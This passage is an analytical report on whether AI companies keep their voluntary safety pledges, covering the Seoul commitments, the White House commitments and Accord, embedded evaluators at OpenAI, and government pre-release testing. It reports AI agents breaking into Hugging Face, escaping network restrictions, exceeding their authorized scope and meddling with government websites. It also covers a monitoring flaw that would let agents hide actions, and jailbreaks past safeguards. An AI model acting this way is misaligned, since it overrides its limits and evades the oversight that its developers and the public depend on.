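| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 6 |

Of the 20 companies, 11 had a framework within about a month of the deadline, and 12 had one by the end of the year. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 against every component of the promise and found that most fell short, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something.

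The Seoul pledge probably led some companies to adopt their frameworks. Over half of the 12 frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and their clustering around the deadline is hard to explain without the pledge. But the pledge had the smallest effect where it would have mattered most, because the three companies that later topped the AI Safety Index had adopted their policies before the Seoul summit.

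Compliance with the Seoul commitments was also weak in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, had published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Chinese companies must legally report some incidents to regulators, but the Future of Life Institute points out that these requirements mostly concern unlawful content and are not directly related to catastrophic risks. The Seoul commitments would therefore have little bearing on a crisis that began with a Chinese model, even if its developer had signed them.

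### What the frameworks contain

Of the 12 frameworks METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six contain both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So at the end of 2025, six of the twenty signatories had a published policy that covered both parts of the fourth commitment's promise not to develop or deploy. METR checked only whether such conditions appear, so a framework with very weak ones still counts.

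In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the wording of each of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. Their organization, SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

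The particular failures are more worrying than the low marks overall, which are unsurprising because aviation has had decades to develop its practices. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and often didn't say who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had.

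These scores measure documents, and a company might behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The AI Safety Index is meant to cover conduct as well. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. Its sources included model documentation, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

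| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Signed, no framework |
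| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | Not signed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Signed, framework published |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Signed, no framework |

The industry's weakest domain was "existential safety", which means preparation for extreme risks from future systems, including loss of control. The grades also show no sign that signing alone made companies more careful. The two companies that signed at Seoul but published no framework average 0.61 overall, and the two that never signed average 0.67, though four companies are far too few for a firm conclusion.

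There are reasons to discount the grades a little. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights, because their customers add their own safeguards. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a political position rather than a safety practice. But the survey and the endorsement are only two of ten indicators in one of six domains. If indicators and domains were weighted equally, these two would account for about 3 percent of the overall score, too little to turn a C into a good grade.

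SaferAI's ranking is similar and also puts Anthropic first, but it isn't quite independent confirmation, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks. A more basic limitation is that neither group can observe the companies' internal practices. The institute has to assume that official company statements are true.

The Index is more useful on whether companies warn outsiders of danger, which a pledge ought to achieve easily. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of a serious incident. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry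 body. In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had shared such information, but it did not disclose which companies had done so or what kinds of incidents were involved.

### Do the promises restrain anyone?

Anthropic had the strongest record on paper, so its policy change in February 2026 is important evidence against the pledges. It revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute describes the new position as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their own pause pledges. These three and Anthropic are four of the six companies whose frameworks covered both development and deployment.

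A critic could argue that Anthropic broke its Seoul promise, because the fourth commitment has no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that its approach was allowed to evolve as long as it gave reasons. Nobody has the authority to settle the matter, and Anthropic's reputation suffered little. Four months later, it still received the highest grade for its safety framework. Other companies have been less open about their revisions. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. This violates the Seoul text, whose only requirement for a company changing its approach is that it explain why.

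Competition is the best explanation for Anthropic's revision. The summit pledge and public criticism both weighed against it. The law may have contributed, since California can now fine a company for violating its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to delete promises they might not keep. There is also a reasonable case for a conditional promise, because a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead.

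If every company promises to stop only when the others stop, all of them can keep their promises without anyone stopping. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support. The Future of Life Institute notes that each wanted several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. None of them defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide. The shared thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul could have served as the trigger.

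Companies sometimes hold back without having promised to. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance. It did not release a model of this kind to the public until June, when it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Anthropic had already dropped its pause pledge by then, so the pledge can't explain the delay. It probably waited because it judged the model dangerous and because its business would have suffered if customers or governments had blamed it for a wave of cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department was more cautious still, and within days it used its powers over exports to order Fable 5 suspended. The Seoul commitments gave none of their parties the power to order a suspension.

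OpenAI's conduct later in the year is the best evidence that companies will actually stop, even when stopping sets them back against competitors. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got past the network restrictions on a training run, the company announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then relayed that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

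The summit pledge is a poor explanation for the two pauses, because OpenAI had signed it more than two years earlier and its text hadn't changed. OpenAI's own framework is a more likely reason for the August pause. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI had said that month that it couldn't rule out that level in cybersecurity for its Astra model. But that policy goes back to 2023, before the Seoul summit. Both pauses also followed incidents, the first of which was very public, so OpenAI would have had reason to fear lawsuits, regulators and angry customers even without a framework. Outsiders can't separate these motives, and several of them probably contributed.

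OpenAI's shelved release comes closest to what the companies promised in Seoul, because tests found a problem and the company didn't deploy. But few businesses would buy an agent that ignores the limits of its task, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. A model that works well for its customers but is dangerous to everyone else would be a harder test, because the company would have to give up revenue to protect people who aren't its customers, with a competitor close behind.

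### Pledges as drafts for law

Defenders of summit pledges can accept most of this and still think the pledges worthwhile because they establish what a responsible developer does, companies then work out how to do it, and legislators later make it compulsory. The history of safety frameworks fits this view fairly well. The idea went from METR to Anthropic in 2023, then into the British government's guidance, and in 2024 into the Seoul summit pledges. By the end of 2025 it was in two sets of rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that, under the code for the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest models need a safety framework before release. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one.

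The rules improve on the pledge in some respects. The EU code requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached yet, whereas the Seoul companies agreed only that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had breached a threshold. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Companies seem to have responded to the rules, as the Future of Life Institute observes that five of them published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

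The summits' share of the credit is less certain. California's legislators could have copied Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy without the Seoul pledge. The pledge brought in more companies, which expanded the range of practices that at least one company already accepts. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 51 percent, almost three times the median. A legislator can cite this finding when a company insists that a requirement is impractical.

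The pledge's weakness has carried over into law too. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework enforces whatever the framework contains, so a company that changes a promise to pause into a promise to consider pausing also reduces its legal duty. All four companies that weakened their pause commitments are among the five that published fuller frameworks. To make the fourth Seoul commitment binding, legislators would have to write the stopping rule into the statute and let someone other than the developer decide when it applies.

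## Have companies kept the safety promises they made to the White House?

The leading American AI companies made safety promises to the US government before they made any in Seoul. Sixteen companies eventually gave the Biden White House the same eight voluntary commitments, and by the end of 2024 they had published evidence of keeping about half of what they had promised. The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for outside audits of companies' safety controls, but its wording is so vague that a company would have trouble violating it.

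### The commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

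The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company slightly behind the leader could release a new model that they didn't cover. In September, the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most advanced model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

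| | The companies promised to | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| 2 | Share information about risks with governments and each other | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
| 5 | Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 4 | 92% |
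| 6 | Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and risks | 7 | 64% |
| 7 | Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| 8 | Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

### How the study scored the companies

The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator as 1 or 0, and recorded a source and a quotation to justify each score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 76 percent, and all four researchers discussed the rest.

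One indicator comes from the seventh commitment, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The White House never explained what this meant, so the researchers asked whether a company explicitly identifies such a team, and whether its documents show that the team has adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. Google and Inflection earned the point because their prelaunch process included trust and safety assessments and their teams could use a full range of tools to block malicious actors. OpenAI scored zero on this indicator but met the other three for the seventh commitment, giving it 75 percent on that commitment. It met 25 of the 30 indicators overall.

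Those 25 points gave OpenAI the highest score, 83 percent, while Apple had the lowest, 13 percent. The average was 52 percent in the study's first version, which also supplies the figures in the table. The version Wang and colleagues published at a conference in October 2025 gives the average as 54 percent in the abstract and 53.3 percent in the results. The first version's detailed scores average 52.3 percent, so 52 is probably the best figure.

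Even the 52 percent average is a little too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for making AI-generated content identifiable, many of them because they had no models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to identify. Without the four indicators that measure this, the average falls to about 46 percent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best by meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program to detect insiders who might steal weights. The results section of the conference version gives the average as 22.9 percent, but this must be a mistake. With eleven companies at zero and none of the other five meeting all three indicators, the average can't exceed (5 × 2/3) ÷ 16, or 20.8 percent.

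The companies most likely to cause a crisis did better than the rest. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 39 percent for the other ten. But even among these six, some promises obviously relevant to preventing crises went largely unmet. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming that covered every risk the White House named. They were also the only companies to get credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with it.

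### What a zero means

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how they detect theft, and some may not have permission to disclose what they have told a government.

Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that it is fair to judge companies on their disclosures, because the companies made these promises in public and say they support transparency. Each company also controls its own score, since it decides what to publish. At least one company met each weight-security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

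This is a good answer to the complaint that the scores are unfair, but it doesn't show whether the weights are safe. The 17 percent measures how much evidence the public has, and the true level of protection could be much higher. Some of the zeros also matter less than they seem to, because several signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mostly sell products built on AI and had few weights of their own to guard.

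The scores can also be too high. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also working against the same commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but a yes-or-no score doesn't distinguish a rushed test from a careful one. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week.

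Some of the promises required little, including the one on bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Transformer found that the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that even a program with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". Microsoft later scored 100 percent on that commitment.

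It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies want customers to know about those anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 42.5 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that, six months after making a pledge, companies publish a report on what they have done to keep it. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its actions to its commitments, which is a simple way to make a pledge easier to check, though companies can overstate their own compliance. For example, Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material that anyone could read, and Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered AI.

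### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord, and all of them except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. As National Law Review explains, it describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The risks they should cover include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
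2. An internal team checks whether the controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, including the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they uncover.

This is a sensible structure, and many banks and manufacturers use something like it. The Accord's controls should also operate during training, which is an important improvement on the 2023 promises, most of which concerned models that a company was about to release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a commitment that began only at release would have come too late. The board committee could be useful too, because its members don't have a product launch to protect, but the Accord doesn't specify what they must do when an auditor finds a serious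 danger.

The main weakness is that the companies say only that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. A company that implements none of them has failed to act on its stated belief, but it hasn't broken a promise. The only firm commitment is that the companies "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices, which they could do for years without agreeing on a standard.

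The Accord also has no deadlines or penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no method for them to follow. Companies don't have to publish the audit reports, so a company could receive a very critical audit, keep it secret, and truthfully announce that independent experts had examined its controls.

### A test from foreign-investment review

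The US government already has a standard for safety promises from companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can allow a risky one if the companies agree to conditions. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A former CFIUS reviewer applies this standard to the Accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* and concludes that the Accord leaves the work of meeting the standard to others.

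The Accord does best on effectiveness. A company that took all four layers seriously would probably catch some dangers it now misses. But the layers contain no rule for stopping a training run or a release, and the reviewer points out that the companies' commercial incentives haven't changed.

It does worse on verification. An outsider can check whether a board committee exists, but needs the auditors' reports to know whether the controls work. The reviewer adds that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can prove that a company has violated commitments worded that way.

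Nobody has the job of monitoring compliance. The White House didn't answer directly when the Associated Press asked in October how it planned to do so. The Accord also has no means of enforcement, though the Federal Trade Commission may have some power over companies that mislead the public about their safety practices.

An agreement that passed the test might require each company to appoint an approved auditor by a fixed date, send the full audit report to CAISSI within 30 days, and suspend a training run if the auditor finds that the monitoring has failed. These clauses are invented, but compliance with each could be checked. CFIUS can get such terms because the President can block the investment if the companies refuse. The companies at the White House needed no permission to continue training models, so Trump would have needed another way to pressure them into comparable terms.

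### What the signatories have done since

The signatories' first responses varied a lot. AP asked all six about their plans in October:

- **OpenAI** said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors, and signed with four of them in November.
- **Anthropic** said it was bringing in independent evaluators and discussing collaborations with industry groups.
- **Meta** pointed to new standards for training, evaluating and releasing its most capable models, and to work on the governance of its board.
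- **Google** referred to a post in which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company does appropriate testing and is helping to establish norms.
- **Nvidia** and **xAI** didn't respond.

Meta's work on its board comes closest to the Accord's fourth layer. Google's response mostly describes work it was already doing. The companies had no deadline to meet.

Anthropic also disclosed that month that its agents had meddled with US government websites. The White House responded that notification was "not optional" and called it a critical national security obligation. The Accord does not require notification, and a written requirement would be easier to enforce.

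### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has publicly done the most to bring in outside evaluators. On 16 November 2026, it announced agreements with four organizations whose staff will work inside the company or with its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord.

But the idea is older than the Accord. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting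 its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

This pilot is probably the best evidence that embedded evaluators can make a crisis less likely. They found weaknesses in a safeguard that matters for loss of control, giving OpenAI a chance to fix them before an agent exploited them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

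The November agreements cover more ground:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
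| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems |

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property, or because providing it is technically infeasible. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from the reports. But OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because they were unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo can also explain publicly how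 the restrictions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do in the summer.

The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can't publish a finding based on what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show this, Apollo can report it. If they don't and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits Apollo's conclusions, so a careful reader might suspect a problem but couldn't know what it was.

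Transluce plans to spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company. This is a significant restriction because some incidents begin with those models. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

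Even so, these terms are better than the ones outside testers had a year earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it gave testers early and final versions of its o3 model and reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". Now some of the assessors will see training data and write their own reports.

The agreements only partly fit the Accord's third layer, which calls for an outsider to check whether a company's controls are working. Much of the new work examines the models instead. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, would fit better, but in November METR and OpenAI still hadn't agreed on its scope. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

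### Who pays, and who chooses

Under the Accord, a company can choose and pay its own auditor. METR avoids part of this problem. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free usage. But METR still needs OpenAI's consent to examine the company's next model, so it isn't fully independent.

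Goodfire is further from a conventional auditor. Mowshowitz thinks its arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which should help a little. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, which gives it considerable control over who does the work.

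### Access like an employee's

OpenAI had promised more than this. In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both pledges came more than two weeks before the Accord, so it can't have caused them. They also set a higher standard, because it is possible to check item by item whether an evaluator has the same access as an employee.

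OpenAI falls well short of that standard. An employee can talk to any colleague, follow internal discussions on Slack and stay for years. The assessors come for weeks or months, and none can read Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She adds in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

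OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved. CNA notes that AI companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, so some caution is reasonable. But that fear would justify secure devices and confidentiality agreements more easily than a list of approved employees, because employees who aren't on the list already know the secrets. If Anthropic's evaluators face similar restrictions, Anthropic won't have kept its pledge either.

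### The dispute over self-policing

The administration regards the Accord as a success. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump praised the Accord's "tremendous self-policing" and compared it to a constitution, and that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump also believes that unrestricted development is the key to beating China, so he sees regulation as harmful to national security.

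National Law Review offers a stronger argument for this approach. Companies know things about their systems that regulators don't, and a rule that prescribes particular safeguards could soon be out of date. A requirement to have working controls and let outsiders test them should last longer. This is a convincing argument for audits over detailed technical rules, but not for making the audits voluntary. Congress could require them and still let companies choose their safeguards. The Accord allows for this, saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

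David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, is much more sceptical. He told AP that the Accord "is no substitute for hard law" and that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". If he is right, OpenAI could move on to at least one new generation during Apollo's four months, so the reports may describe models it has already replaced.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October. They had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly committed to far more. OpenAI says it fired the three for violating clear policies on sensitive information, while the researchers blame "fear and unclear rules". Whichever account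 is correct, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with outside researchers will probably be more careful about what they tell the new assessors.

There is also some evidence against relying on a company's internal team alone. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, the findings also go to outsiders and the board, which should make them harder to ignore. But the directors can still let a launch go ahead, and nobody has to tell the public or the government that they did.

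Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but called it only "a start". OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It may be more informative than the first, because Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

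## What do government testers do under their agreements with AI companies?

Government testers examine AI models before release under agreements with the companies, the oldest from 2024. These agreements are separate from the White House Accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor. The testers have found weaknesses that companies then fixed. But none of the agreements lets them block a model's release, and when the US government wanted a model withdrawn in June 2026, it used its export control powers instead.

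### How a testing agreement works

The American agreements began in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind. They record what the parties intend to do, and Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that they are not legally binding. Under the terms in ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce the risks.

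The company has to start the examination, because outsiders may not know that a new model exists. The company then decides which version to provide. Under agreements that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

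Testers learn different things from a model with safeguards than from one without. If a model with safeguards refuses to help design a pathogen, a tester can't tell whether it would be able to help without them. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past them, and testing with them shows how hard that is. A thorough examination needs both, although the May agreements allow companies to provide a model without safeguards but don't require them to.

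The American tests concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Agents are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, says in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes along the way. This is a big problem for assessing the risk of loss of control, since an agent could break into another company's servers while completing its task perfectly.

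The testers give their findings to the company, which decides what to fix. They can also warn other parts of the government. According to MeriTalk, CAISI's 2025 mandate includes coordinating evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

The main arrangements compare as follows.

| | US agreements of 2024 | US agreements of May 2026 | US order of June 2026 | UK AISI |
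|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Any developer that volunteers | Leading developers that volunteer |
| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release, possibly without safeguards | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before release |
| Subject | Capabilities and safety risks | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | Advanced cyber capabilities | Capabilities and risk of misuse |
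| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their agreements in 2026 to match the administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That brought five companies under the new terms, but not Meta. The authorities didn't say what they had renegotiated, as Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* points out, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers gained or lost access.

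### What the testers have found

The clearest evidence that this testing helps comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. OpenAI said that soon after it released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in it. A skilled attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its systems in response.

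Anthropic similarly reported that government testers had found several ways past its safeguards, including one general enough that the company redesigned part of the system instead of patching that one flaw.

These discoveries were useful, and the companies had evidently not made them on their own. But both accounts come from the companies, which have little reason to publicize a finding they ignored. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but officials haven't named the models. A few known successes are not enough to estimate how often testing finds a serious problem or how often a company leaves one unfixed.

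Testers also miss flaws in safeguards. In the weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Researchers at Amazon found a narrower jailbreak, and their report reached the US government within three days of the launch.

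### Why Fable 5 was offline for 18 days

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

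Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to the Amazon report. With the technique in that report, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic then gave other models the same work, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

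If this is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government hasn't published a reply. An official could reasonably have been more worried that the safeguards could be bypassed at all than about what this bypass produced. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using its full ability to attack computer systems.

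Anthropic and the government were also already in conflict. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and by May the two sides were in court. No public evidence shows that this dispute led to the directive, but the government can't easily dispel that suspicion while it withholds its reasons.

On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that this was 18 days after the suspension began. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks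 more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI hasn't confirmed this publicly. If its researchers already thought so when the Commerce Department suspended the model on 12 June, the department either didn't ask its own testers or didn't treat their opinion as decisive.

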